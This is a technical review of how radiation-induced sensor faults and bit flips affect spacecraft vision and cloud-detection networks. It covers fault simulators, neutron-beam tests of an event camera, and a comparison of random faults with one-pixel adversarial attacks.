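$$S^{-2.25}\, I^{0.69}\ \text{(CCD)}, \qquad S^{-3.07}\, I^{0.5}\ \text{(CMOS)}.$$

Halving the pixel size of a CMOS sensor therefore multiplies the defects per square millimetre by about 8.4. Four times as many pixels fit in that area, so the share of hot pixels roughly doubles. ISO probably appears in this formula because amplification makes faint defects visible.

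For the comet images in their preprint *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues drew the brightness of broken pixels at random between 0 and 255 instead of calculating it from exposure and ISO. They chose the number of broken pixels so that the dataset would contain enough examples. They explain that nobody could predict how many defects Astrone KI's camera would have, because the mission was in an early design phase and had no set lifetime.

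This choice is reasonable for training a program to recognise broken pixels, but not for estimating how often a mission would fail, because the numbers don't correspond to any particle flux or time in space. The upper limit of 150 pixels is 0.014 per cent of the picture. At Hubble's current share of hot pixels, 2.38 per cent, a picture of this size would have about 25,000, although most would be too faint to see in a short exposure. The random brightness values also don't reproduce the long tail in Hubble's data.

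Two further simplifications affect what a program can learn from the pictures. The simulator's tool for adding defects overwrites pixel values, whereas real dark current adds to the light from the scene. The simulator also draws new settings for each picture, so the pictures don't follow a continuous flight path. A program trained on this dataset can therefore analyze only one picture at a time and can't look for defects that stay in the same place from one picture to the next.

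### Close pairs, spreading defects and dead lines

Even a few broken pixels can cause trouble if they are close together. Gallon and colleagues cite NASA's asteroid mission OSIRIS-REx, where more than three broken pixels in a small neighbourhood could lead software to misdetect objects on the surface. The cameras on OSIRIS-REx and the Saturn probe Cassini had many broken pixels in total, but these were not a critical problem for either mission.

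Close pairs are more common than intuition suggests, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. Among n defects there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the defects fall at random on N pixels, the chance that a given pair is close enough for one to lie in the 5 × 5 square centred on the other is about 24/N. The chance of at least one such pair is then

$$P \approx 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{24}{N}\right).$$

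For the comet camera, which has about a million pixels, 150 defects give a 23 per cent chance of a close pair, and 300 give a 64 per cent chance. *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage* (2019) notes that smaller pixels make such pairs more likely because they raise the defect rate.

Chapman's group found even more close pairs than this formula predicts, at least within 3 × 3 squares, possibly because a single particle sometimes damages neighbouring pixels. A simulation that scatters defects independently will therefore contain too few pairs. Gallon and colleagues list settings for the number of broken pixels, their brightness and their associated lines, but not for clustering.

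In a colour camera, a defect in one pixel also spreads to its neighbours. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Software then estimates the two missing colours from nearby pixels, a step called demosaicing. The simplest version averages the nearest pixels that measured the missing colour. If a green pixel is 200 steps too bright, the pixels above, below, left and right of it each take a quarter of their green value from it, so they become 50 steps too green. The same defect in a red pixel corrupts nine pixels: the pixel itself, its four direct neighbours, which become 100 steps too red, and its four diagonal neighbours, which become 50 steps too red.

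The comet simulator copies this effect with a cross of five pixels, in which each neighbour gets a value halfway between the defect and the working pixel on its other side. The cross reproduces the errors in the direct neighbours of a red defect but omits those in the diagonal ones. Saving the picture as a JPEG spreads the error further, because JPEG compresses pixels in blocks. Coelho Silva Meneses found that demosaicing and compression together spread the damage especially widely when two hot pixels lie within a 5 × 5 square. A monochrome camera that stores uncompressed pictures avoids both effects.

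Broken lines come from faults in the shared circuits that a sensor uses to read out a picture. These circuits select one row or column at a time, and if one fails, the whole line turns black or white. Some CCD designs can lose only rows or only columns, while a CMOS sensor can lose either. A picture from Cassini has about 13 such lines after an electronics failure. In CCDs, a hot pixel can also leave a fainter line in the direction of readout. The simulator gives all these fainter lines in a picture the same direction because the readout circuit can't move.

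The main weakness of this fault catalogue is that much of its evidence on pixels comes from consumer cameras and phones on the ground. Chapman's group concluded, for instance, that pixels stuck at full white or black are rarer than people think, because observers often mistake hot pixels with a large offset for stuck ones. Gallon and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed this in space, where stronger radiation might produce more stuck pixels.

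Of the borrowed results, the straight-line response should transfer fairly well, since Hubble's dark-frame correction also relies on it. The number of defects and how much they cluster are less certain, because different particles strike a sensor in deep space than on the ground.

### A detector for stray sunlight

The simulator places every fault itself, so it can also produce a label mask, a second picture that marks each faulty pixel. Each of the dataset's 5,000 pictures has four masks and two yes-or-no labels for blur and vignetting, which affect the whole picture. For dust, pixels and lines, the pattern that the simulator adds also serves as the mask. For straylight, the simulator renders the scene with and without flares and subtracts one picture from the other.

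In a follow-up paper, *Onboard-Targeted Segmentation of Straylight in Space Camera Sensors*, Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to find such faults pixel by pixel (segmentation). They first trained a network on dust, broken pixels, lines and straylight together. It did well on flares, and they then narrowed the work to straylight. The final network therefore detects a fault that radiation doesn't cause, and the team published no scores for broken pixels or lines. The study is still the first test of whether the dataset can be used to train a fault detector.

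The network was trained first on 7,962 pictures of flares in everyday scenes and then on 800 of a set of 1,000 comet pictures. Three metrics describe its performance. Precision is the share of the pixels it marked that belonged to a flare, recall is the share of flare pixels it marked, and intersection over union is the overlap between the marked and true flare areas divided by the total area they cover.

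| Training | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday flares only | 0.259 | 0.403 | 0.188 |
| Everyday flares, then comet pictures | 0.908 | 0.958 | 0.873 |

Before training on comet pictures, the network kept marking the Sun as a flare. The steep improvement after that training shows how much the network depended on training pictures that resembled the test pictures. All of the comet pictures were synthetic, with flares from a fixed set of patterns, so the scores for a real camera could be much lower. The team left tests on real pictures to future work.

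The navigation software would ignore the pixels that the network marks and use the rest. Missing an entire flare is therefore worse than misjudging its outline, so Gallon and colleagues also counted whole flares. At first the network seemed to find only 31 per cent of them, because the dataset's masks split some flares into pieces. Where a broken line crossed a flare, the mask assigned those pixels to the line, and each remaining piece counted as a separate flare. After the team smoothed over these gaps, the score rose to 99 per cent without any change to the network. Anyone who uses the dataset to train a detector for broken pixels or lines should check for similar errors where faults overlap.

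The follow-up also notes that flares can appear and fade within moments, while broken pixels persist, so a detector could use several pictures to find the broken pixels. The dataset can't be used to train such a detector because its pictures don't form a sequence.

### An event camera in a neutron beam

The second simulator is for an event camera, in which each pixel works independently and produces output only when the light falling on it changes by a certain proportion. Each output, called an event, contains the pixel's position, the time in microseconds and whether the light became brighter (ON) or darker (OFF). A still scene produces almost no data, which suits small satellites with little power. The camera can also show how its sensor reacts to a particle over thousandths of a second.

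Roffe, Akolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Neutron-Induced, Single-Event Effects on Neuromorphic Event-based Vision Sensor*, exposed a 640 by 480 pixel event camera to neutrons at Los Alamos National Laboratory over two days in November 2019. The neutron energies ranged from 0.1 to more than 600 MeV. For most measurements the lens cap stayed on, so nearly all events came from radiation or the sensor's own noise. The team recorded with the sensor facing the beam and turned 90 degrees from it.

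The sensor recorded both clusters, which were bursts of events in a small area (often fewer than 10 pixels across), and line segments, which were streaks. When the sensor was side-on to the beam, it recorded five to seven times as many lines as when it faced the beam, and roughly half as many clusters. The longest lines reached 300 pixels side-on, compared with 30 to 50 facing the beam. The total number of events did not differ significantly, probably because fewer particles hit a sensor from the side but each one crosses more pixels.

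The timing was the same for both patterns. The beam delivers a 625-microsecond pulse of neutrons about 100 times a second. The affected pixels produced a burst of ON events during each pulse, then OFF events for about 10 milliseconds as they settled. Overall, there were three ON events for every OFF event. The team concluded that particles briefly increased the current in the light-sensing part of the pixel, because bit flips in the camera's memory should have produced a random mix of ON and OFF events.

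Their suggestion that the neutron may decay into a proton and an electron on its way through the sensor is less convincing. A free neutron lasts about 15 minutes on average and crosses a chip in a tiny fraction of a second, so almost no neutrons would decay there. The streaks are much more likely to come from charged fragments produced when neutrons collide with nuclei.

The camera recovered after every pulse, and the team found no permanent damage. This is good evidence that the camera can recover from short disturbances, but weaker evidence that it didn't develop hot pixels. Its pixels respond only to change, so they would hardly react to a steady rise in dark current, at least until it became large. The test could therefore have missed early damage of the kind that accumulates in Hubble's camera.

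To see whether radiation would hide a real signal, Roffe and colleagues filmed a swinging pendulum with the beam on and off. They divided the number of events from the pendulum by the number from radiation and obtained a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.355, which implies that about 77% of events came from the pendulum. The ratio is specific to that scene and beam, since it would rise with a faster pendulum and fall with a stronger beam. It should be much higher with natural neutrons, which are far sparser than those in the beam.

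The team could still work out the pendulum's frequency with the neutron beam on. Its estimates of the direction of movement with and without radiation had a correlation of 0.72. The team concluded that radiation did not affect the calculation, but that is too strong, because this correlation leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. Some of the difference may have come from the pendulum rather than the neutrons, and the correlation between two recordings without the beam would have helped to separate the two effects.

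### Turning the recordings into a noise generator

The team used these measurements to build Event-RINSE, a program that adds radiation noise to any event recording. The user chooses λ, the rate of noise bursts per microsecond, and θ, the angle at which particles arrive. The program then works in four steps.

1. In each time step it starts a burst with probability λe^(−λ), which for small rates is almost exactly λ.
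2. It picks a random starting pixel and decides on the shape. The probability of a cluster is |cos(θ + ε)|, where ε is a small random error, and otherwise the burst is a line in a random direction.
3. For each pixel in the shape, it adds ON events over about 2,000 microseconds, with a probability that follows a bell curve.
4. After a pause of about 100 microseconds, it adds OFF events that become rarer with time. Their probability falls as e^(−t/β), with β = 5,200 microseconds, and they end after about 8,000 microseconds.

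The simulated ON phase differed by 5 per cent from that of the average burst in the real recordings, and the OFF phase by 12.3 per cent. The team had built the model from the same experiment, so these errors show how well it fits that data, not how well it would predict noise in another camera or beam.

The rule for choosing shapes produces almost only clusters when particles arrive head-on and almost only lines when they arrive from the side, although the real sensor recorded both shapes at both angles. In orbit, particles come from many directions at once, so a user would have to mix runs with different angles. The random starting times match conditions in space better than they match the beam, where particles arrived in regular pulses. The length of each burst may still partly reflect those pulses, because they lasted about as long as the sharpest bursts in the recordings and the experiment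 could not separate the length of the pulse from the pixel's reaction time.

### Recognising digits under radiation

A second experiment tested what radiation does to a program that interprets events. Roffe, Akolkar and colleagues, in *Radiation-Induced Noise Resilience of Neuromorphic Architectures*, published in 2023, used an algorithm called HOTS, short for "hierarchy of time surfaces". For each event, HOTS looks at the surrounding pixels and asks how recently each of them last had an event of the same sign. It converts the delay into a number between 0 and 1,

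$$s = e^{-|t - t_0|/\tau},$$

where t is the time of the present event, t₀ the time of the earlier one and τ a constant. A pixel that has just been active scores near 1, and one whose last event was τ ago scores 0.37. The resulting map is a time surface. HOTS sorts these maps into typical patterns, repeats the process over larger areas in three layers, and passes the result to a small neural network. Here the task was to recognise handwritten digits from event recordings.

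This time the team exposed two small computer boards to the neutron beam, but not the camera, for about four days while the boards ran HOTS on stored recordings. The team estimated that the boards received as many particles as they would in 240 years in the orbit of the International Space Station. Neutrons corrupted some of the time surfaces, and one value that should have been at most 1 jumped to about 5,000. None of these errors reduced recognition accuracy.

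By the first section's definitions, every silent data corruption was tolerable and none was critical. This is more reassuring if many errors occurred. If only 30 did, for example, the true share of critical errors could still be as high as 10 per cent. The team also excluded crashes, which they attributed to the operating system, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the whole computer would have stopped working.

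Noise in the camera's data was much more harmful. When the team added bursts with Event-RINSE, accuracy fell at only five bursts per second. At around 80, it was 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten digits. Accuracy fell less for digits with more varied shapes, such as 5, than for the digit 1. Each burst adds several hundred false events, but the boards in the beam had only enough memory to use the first 100 events of each recording. A single burst could therefore outnumber the real events, and the team expects that using more events would help. They also consider such high noise rates unlikely outside extreme conditions.

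The team then changed variables inside HOTS directly. When they corrupted s or the constant τ in 10 per cent of events, accuracy dropped below 25 per cent. This test identifies the sensitive parts of the program, but the boards in the beam never had errors on that scale. A computer can catch some of these errors by repeating a calculation or rejecting any s above 1.

### Comparing the two simulators

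The comet simulator covers more kinds of fault, including broken pixels that represent damage lasting months or years. Event-RINSE covers only one kind, which lasts about a hundredth of a second, but it bases the fault's shape and timing on real measurements. An engineer's knowledge may be enough to simulate faults that depend mostly on the camera's design, such as broken lines, but the ratio of ON to OFF events and the length of the OFF phase had to be measured with a particle beam.

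The two sets of faults are not interchangeable either. In an ordinary camera with a 0.1-second exposure, a cluster would appear as a bright spot in one frame, a line segment would appear as a streak, and OFF events would have no equivalent. A modeller could use the shapes from Event-RINSE to fill the gap in the comet simulator, but would have to discard the timing and measure the brightness separately.

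Neither simulator supplies a fault rate. Gallon and colleagues chose the number of broken pixels by hand, and Event-RINSE users set the number of bursts themselves. Roffe and colleagues could have derived separate cross-sections for clusters and lines from the beam experiment, but they reported events per second and patterns instead. They recommended tests with protons and heavy ions as the next step.

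## A cloud-detection network tested with hot pixels, dark current and streaks

Gallon and colleagues trained a network to detect camera faults. Lange and colleagues, from the University of Liechtenstein and AIKO, a European company that develops machine learning for spacecraft, measured how much such faults harm three cloud-detection networks. They added hot pixels, dark current and streaks to the satellite pictures given to the networks. In a separate experiment, they flipped bits in the networks' weights.

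Software on board a satellite can delete cloudy pictures to save radio bandwidth. It can also have the satellite photograph the cloudy areas again later, as *Self-Configuring nnU-Nets Detect Clouds in Satellite Images* (Grabowski, Ziaja and colleagues, 2022) mentions. *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (2023) describes CloudScout, the network on Φ-Sat-1, as arguably the first neural network to detect clouds on board. CloudScout classified each picture as a whole, while some later detectors label every pixel.

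A satellite that mistakenly keeps a cloudy picture wastes some bandwidth, but deleting a clear one loses the picture permanently.

### Three networks and fifty pictures

Lange and colleagues used a U-Net, the type of network that AIKO's engineers said they deploy on spacecraft for cloud detection. A U-Net labels every pixel in an image. Its first half, the encoder, condenses the image step by step, and its second half, the decoder, expands the result back to full size. Skip connections preserve fine detail by carrying intermediate results straight from the encoder to the decoder.

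The pictures came from 95-Cloud, a public set of satellite images in which people have marked the clouds. The team trained three U-Nets from different random starting weights, each for about three hours on roughly 16,000 pictures, and kept about 4,000 pictures for testing. They used only 50 of the test pictures for the fault experiments, because the full test set would have needed 80 times as much computing, or several weeks. Without faults, the networks scored as follows on those 50 pictures:

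| Network | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91.2% | 93.5% | 84.1% |
| Second | 91.6% | 87.7% | 93.0% |
| Third | 90.4% | 84.7% | 94.8% |
| Average | 91.1% | 88.6% | 90.7% |

Accuracy is the share of all pixels labelled correctly, while precision and recall refer to cloud pixels. The three networks are almost equally accurate but make different mistakes. The first misses 16 per cent of the cloud, while the third misses 5 per cent but marks more clear ground as cloud. Lange and colleagues average the three in their fault results, which hides any difference in how well each one tolerates damage.

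The 50 pictures were slightly easier than the full test set, on which the average accuracy was 88.9 per cent. This matters little when comparing a picture with its own damaged copy. The larger problem is that so small a sample can miss rare scenes. If a difficult kind of scene, such as snow, makes up 2 per cent of all pictures, a random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of containing none.

### Adding sensor faults to the pictures

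AIKO's engineers simulated hot pixels, dark current and streaks because, they said, all three are very common in pictures from working spacecraft. They brightened some pixels to simulate hot pixels, added fixed-pattern noise for dark current, and gave a run of successive pixels the same wrong value for a streak. They placed the faults at random, increased each disturbance step by step (for instance by adding more faulty pixels), and ran the undamaged networks on the results.

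Performance fell as the noise increased. Dark current and streaks lowered it most, and hot pixels had a relatively mild effect.

This ranking depends on how the team scaled each disturbance. Hot-pixel count and dark-current strength have no common unit, so a steeper decline for dark current may only mean that its scale extended to more severe levels. The paper's text gives no numerical noise levels, and the team did not tie the levels to a radiation dose, exposure time, temperature or orbit, so the strongest dark current tested could correspond to a month in space or a century.

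Average accuracy also makes scattered faults look mild, because each one affects only a small part of the picture. If a picture of 400 × 400 pixels has 100 hot pixels, and each one makes the network mislabel a 3 × 3 square around it, at most 900 of the 160,000 labels become wrong and accuracy falls by at most about 0.56 percentage points. Dark current can lower accuracy much further because it changes pixels across the whole picture.

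The formula for harmful errors in the first section uses the probability of a wrong decision, which even a good measurement of accuracy does not give. Suppose the satellite deletes every picture that is more than 70 per cent cloud. The 900 wrong labels can change that decision only if the network's original estimate of cloud cover was within 0.56 percentage points of 70 per cent. The fault would therefore be tolerable for most pictures but critical for a few. Lange and colleagues could have counted the critical cases by applying a threshold to the networks' output.

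*Reliability of Neural Networks in Space* (Haser and Förstner, 2022) independently supports one part of the ranking. It presents a tool that injects sensor damage and bit flips into vision networks. In the first results, damage to a connected area of the sensor appeared to affect a network more than the same number of lost pixels scattered at random. Streaks may well do more harm per pixel than hot pixels, which are mostly not connected. This is probably because a vision network combines each pixel with its neighbours, and healthy neighbours can outweigh one bad value more easily than a whole line of them.

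Lange and colleagues simulated hot pixels by making them brighter, which is closer to real damage than painting them white, so the simulation is fairly realistic in this respect. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025), a review of methods for dating photographs from camera defects, cites a study in which only 2 to 3 per cent of defective pixels were fully saturated at ISO 1600. It also cites two samples in which 56 and 78 per cent of the hot pixels had an offset, extra brightness that a fast shutter can't remove.

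The random placement is less realistic if the team drew new positions for each picture, as their description suggests. Real damage stays in place and operators can subtract it, so the test measures the harm when nobody has recalibrated the camera. But an unlucky cluster of bad pixels would also appear in every picture from a real camera, and averaging over random patterns hides the effect of such a cluster.

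Lange and colleagues contrast the mild effect of hot pixels with one-pixel attacks, in which an attacker fools a network by changing a single pixel. They conclude that radiation faults and adversarial examples need different treatment, and they doubt that adversarial training (training a network on attacked pictures) is worthwhile in space, since it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The conclusion is probably right, because an attacker searches for the most harmful pixel, while radiation hits pixels at random. But the experiment adds little evidence for it. A one-pixel attack usually counts as successful when a classifier changes its single answer for a picture, whereas the team averaged over the labels of many pixels and pictures. They also didn't attack their own U-Nets, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

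### Two injection tools that did not work

To emulate faults in the computer, the team first tried Nvidia's NVBitFI, which injects faults into a program as it runs on a GPU. They preferred it because radiation strikes hardware, but its documentation did not explain how to use it with machine learning. Another group's modified version included example networks, but these were too old or written in C. AIKO's engineers also didn't know how to set it up for a space application.

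The team got further with LLTFI, which injects faults at a lower software level than most such tools. The trained network must first be converted from the exchange format ONNX to MLIR, and then to LLVM-IR, a form close to machine code. The first conversion failed because the converter could not handle the decoder layers that enlarge the picture. Replacing those layers didn't help, but using a newer version of the converter solved the problem. The second conversion failed with an error that neither the researchers nor AIKO's engineers could fix. The team informed the developers of both tools and published the failed attempt along with their code.

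Lange and colleagues' conclusion that the few existing fault-injection tools could not support a modern cloud detector is too broad. They rejected TensorFI partly because it didn't support TensorFlow 2, but its successor, TensorFI2, does. In *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) used TensorFI2 to inject 155,000 faults into a U-Net with 31 million weights and other stored parameters. They had to modify the tool to keep its memory use down, so the complaint that these tools take a lot of work is still valid.

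### How one bit turns 12 into 53 billion

With no working tool, Lange and colleagues changed the stored weights directly. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight bits for an exponent e, and 23 bits for a fraction m, called the mantissa. Its value is

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1+m).$$

Their example is a weight of about 12.38, which is 1.548 × 2³. The stored exponent is therefore 130, or 10000010 in binary. Flipping the third bit from the left, which is worth 32, turns it into 10100010, or 162. The new value is

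$$1.548 \times 2^{\,162-127} = 1.548 \times 2^{35} \approx 5.3 \times 10^{10},$$

about 53 billion. One flipped bit has multiplied the weight by 2³². (The team print the original weight as 12.38249, but their result of 53,192,740,864 is 2³² times 12.3849, so they probably dropped a digit and added another.)

Flipping other exponent bits would change the same weight very differently. Flipping the lowest bit would double it to about 24.8. The highest bit is already 1, so flipping it would shrink the weight to about 3.6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is practically zero. Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 2, so their highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸ or produces a value that isn't a number. A weight of 1.5, for instance, has the stored exponent 01111111, and flipping its first bit gives 11111111, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number".

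Bit flips outside the exponent are milder. A mantissa flip changes a weight by at most half its value, and a sign flip changes it from w to −w.

### What 19,800 flips did

Each U-Net had 44 layers. In each layer, the team flipped one random bit and ran the network on the 50 pictures, repeating this 50 times each for exponent, mantissa and sign bits. The three networks required 3 × 44 × 3 × 50 = 19,800 flips, which took ten hours.

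Most flips had a negligible effect on accuracy. Exponent flips did the most damage, especially in the first and last layers. Sign flips did some harm, but only in the first layers. Mantissa flips sometimes improved the result, as a small random change to an imperfect network can do by chance on a set of 50 images.

According to the paper's abstract, not all faults are as devastating as earlier work had claimed. That is fair for a typical bit flip, but a threat model also needs to include the rare, damaging ones. If one flip in 50 reduced accuracy from 91 to 50 per cent and the other 49 had no effect, the average would fall by less than one point, but an operator would care mostly about that one flip. The team plotted the best and worst results next to the average, which reveals such cases but not how common they are. Fifty flips are also a small sample for estimating how often a rare outcome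 occurs. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues used 1,550 per layer to estimate failure rates to within 2.5 percentage points. By the same formula, 50 flips for each network and type of bit give a margin of error of about 14 points.

The averages would need two further adjustments before they could be used as probabilities for natural upsets. First, they would need to reflect how often particles hit each part of a weight. If every bit of a 32-bit weight is equally exposed, 72 per cent of flips hit the mantissa, 25 per cent the exponent and 3 per cent the sign. Second, they would need to account for layer size. A layer of 3 × 3 filters with 32 input and 32 output channels has about 9,200 weights, while one with 512 of each has about 2.4 million. A random particle is 256 times as likely to hit the larger layer, but the experiment gave every layer the same number of flips. Both adjustments should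 lower the average damage per flip, the second because the large layers in a U-Net are in the middle, where flips did less harm.

Lange and colleagues chose single flips because AIKO's engineers considered heavy corruption unlikely, but there may be more than one flip. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) cites records from orbit and radiation tests in which commercial memory had at least hundreds of flipped bits a day. Suppose a computer with 4 gigabytes of unprotected memory has 300 flips a day, and a U-Net with 31 million 32-bit weights occupies about 3 per cent of that memory. About nine flips a day will then occur in the weights. If the computer reloads the weights from a clean copy on every 90-minute orbit, they will usually contain one flip or none, but if it never reloads them, they will contain about 260 after a month. The single-flip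 test therefore suits a system that reloads or repairs its weights often, although even then some particles corrupt more than one bit.

### The disagreement over sensitive layers

According to Lange and colleagues, Haser and Förstner had found that 700 bit flips reduced a network's accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to that of a coin toss, and had concluded that faults in later layers do more harm than faults in early ones. In the cloud networks, exponent flips did more harm in the first and last layers than in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant.

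Both findings can be true for the networks tested. In a simple chain of layers, an error near the start must pass through all the later layers, which may weaken it. In a U-Net, skip connections carry the output of the early layers almost directly to the end. The number of faults also differed, and 700 flips affect a much larger share of the weights in a small digit network than in a U-Net.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues give the best independent evidence, although their U-Net labelled road scenes for cars rather than clouds. As in the cloud networks, faults in the deepest layers did the least harm. Flipped weights did more harm in the encoder than in the decoder, which the team attribute partly to the skip connections. Flipped biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results, did more harm in the decoder. This is because most layers are followed by a step that replaces every negative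 number with zero. The step usually removes the error when a flip makes a negative bias enormous, but it lets enormous positive values through. Only 9 per cent of the biases were positive in one early encoder layer, compared with 94 per cent in the last main decoder layer.

The most sensitive parameters were scaling factors called gammas, which appear throughout the network in steps that keep its values in a convenient range. Many gammas lie between 1 and 2, so flipping the highest exponent bit turns them into "not a number", which spreads through every later calculation and ruins the whole output. The team removed this weakness without adding any computation by merging the gammas into the neighbouring weights, although this made the biases more sensitive. The sign and size of the stored numbers are therefore a better guide to what needs protection than a general rule about early or late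 layers.

A single bit flip could also cause a critical error in a cloud detector. The road network's last layer has one bias for each of six classes. Flipping the highest exponent bit of one bias made the network predict that class either everywhere or nowhere, and changed 34 per cent of the labels on average. The same fault in a cloud detector with a similar last layer could make it mark every picture as entirely cloudy, and the satellite would delete them all until someone reloaded the weights.

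### Earlier and later tests

There was little earlier work to compare these experiments with, according to the literature review that accompanied them. Lange and colleagues began with two popular papers on machine learning in orbit, followed the papers they cited and the papers that cited them, and added 97 papers from a list connected with OPS-SAT, a European test satellite. They reduced the resulting 362 documents to 63 that propose and test machine learning aboard satellites in Earth orbit. Seven of these include runs in space, 30 use space-related hardware on the ground and 26 use only software. Only three of the 63 evaluate a way to make a network more robust to natural hazards, and two of those three used handwritten digits.

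Even the runs in orbit provide little evidence about the effects of radiation, because the researchers had no radiation-free run for comparison. Tests on the ground often examined only the hardware. One group irradiated a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, for six hours and saw a latch-up after five hours, but did not measure how it affected the network's output.

Lange and colleagues write in their review that 61 of the 63 papers mention "radiation" or "temperature" fewer than six times, which is misleading. In their table, 13 papers mention radiation six times or more, one of them 36 times. The figure of 61 is correct only if it includes papers that mention one word fewer than six times but the other more often.

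The search also missed relevant work. The team acknowledge leaving out a study that put such a system in a particle beam, and they point to radiation research by the University of Pittsburgh group that ran the event-camera tests. Their table also omits *Are Cloud Detection U-Nets Robust Against in-Orbit Image Acquisition Conditions?* (Grabowski, Ziaja and colleagues, 2022), which, judging by its title, addresses nearly the same question as their own image test. The review is good evidence that people who propose networks for satellites rarely test them against radiation, but weaker evidence of how much radiation research exists.

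Much of the work since then has concentrated on the weights. *Scalable neural pushbroom architectures for real-time denoising of hyperspectral images onboard satellites* (2026) aims to design a network that detects corrupted weights and produces a slightly worse picture instead of failing. *ESupNNet* (2026) proposes a supervising network that detects errors from flipped bits in another network's parameters, and Earth observation is one of its uses. Wang and colleagues describe RedNet, a satellite system that gives sensitive layers more protection and allows for upsets that strike neighbouring memory cells together. They warn that compressing a network can change which parts are sensitive, so engineers should reassess the protection afterwards. When Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues removed 99 per cent of their U-Net's parameters, for example, it became more sensitive to each flip but had only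 a hundredth as many bits for a particle to hit.

Sensor faults have received less attention. Gallon and colleagues developed a straylight network that can mark damaged parts of an image, but they did not measure how the damage affects another network's decisions. No replication of the cloud-detection test had been found by October 2026.

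## Random faults compared with one-pixel and bit-flip attacks

Lange and colleagues did not attack their own cloud detectors, but published attacks on other networks and some simple algebra give a rough idea of how much more harm a chosen fault does than a random one. The difference is enormous for some faults and very small for others.

### Searching for the worst pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed only one pixel of a picture, to any colour. Their attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights, only the probability it assigns to each class. They found the pixel using differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them to make better ones.

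1. The search starts with 400 random candidates. Each consists of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values.
2. It makes 400 new candidates, each by taking one existing candidate and adding half the difference between two others. (The paper prints a sum instead of a difference, probably by mistake, since the team says it used the usual formula.)
3. It runs the network on the picture with each new pixel. A new candidate replaces its parent if it brings the network closer to a wrong answer.
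4. It repeats this for up to 100 generations and stops early once the attack has clearly worked.

The team tested the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, and on larger photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They also used a version of CIFAR-10 from a Kaggle competition, whose organisers had blurred, rotated or clipped some pictures and added a few random bad pixels to others. The last column gives the success rate when the team tried random pixels instead.

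| Pictures | Network | Searched pixel | Random pixels, many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | AllConv | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10, original | AllConv | 22.6% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, original | Network in Network | 35.2% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, original | VGG16 | 31.4% | not tested |
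| ImageNet | AlexNet | 16.0% | not tested |

The lower rates on the original CIFAR-10 better show how often the attack causes an error, because the team attacked only pictures that the network had classified correctly, whereas on the Kaggle version they also included pictures it already got wrong. The ImageNet figure comes from 150 pictures, of which about 24 changed class, so the true rate could easily be 10 or 22 per cent.

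The random column is an upper limit on how often a hot pixel would fool the network, because it counts a picture as fooled if any one of many random pixels worked, and a hot pixel amounts to only one try per picture. The paper gives the number of tries as 100 per picture in one place and 80,000 in another. If all pictures were equally vulnerable, AllConv's 49.7 per cent would mean that a single random pixel works 0.7 per cent of the time with 100 tries, and 0.0009 per cent of the time with 80,000. The real average could be much higher, because very vulnerable pictures are fooled on the first try and the later tries add nothing.

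A hot pixel can also change in fewer ways than the attacker's pixel, because it can only become brighter. Its effect often shrinks before the image reaches the network. If software reduces a picture from 1,000 × 1,000 to 227 × 227 pixels by averaging, each new pixel combines about 19 old ones, and a defect of 200 brightness levels shrinks to about 10.

### Why a searched change beats a random one

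The simplest classifier multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and decides by the sign of the total:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b .$$

The margin m is the distance of this score from zero. A change δ to the picture moves the score by w · δ, which can never exceed ‖w‖ ‖δ‖, the length of the weight vector times the length of the change. To move the score by m, an attacker therefore needs a change of length at least

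$$\|\delta\|_{\text{worst}} = \frac{m}{\|w\|},$$

and achieves this by changing every input in proportion to its weight, in the harmful direction.

A random change mostly wastes its length. If δ has length r and points in a random direction, some inputs push the score up and others push it down. The total shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of r‖w‖/√d. For a typical shift to equal the margin, the length must be

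$$r \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{m}{\|w\|} .$$

The random change has to be √d times as long as the attacker's, where d is the number of inputs. A 224 × 224 pixel colour picture has 150,528 inputs, so the factor is about 388.

The chance of a wrong answer also falls steeply as random changes get shorter. For large d the shift follows a bell curve, so the probability that it crosses the boundary is

$$P \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,m}{r\,\|w\|}\right),$$

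where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the length given above this is 16 per cent. At half that length it is 2.3 per cent, and at a fifth it is about three in ten million.

Neural networks behave similarly to linear classifiers if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to the picture. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) separated the two kinds of robustness for linear and quadratic classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) then proved the √d gap for any classifier whose boundaries curve little enough. The proof also covers an attacker who can search only some of the possible directions. An attacker limited to a random hundredth of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the unrestricted worst case, a change that may still be too small to see.

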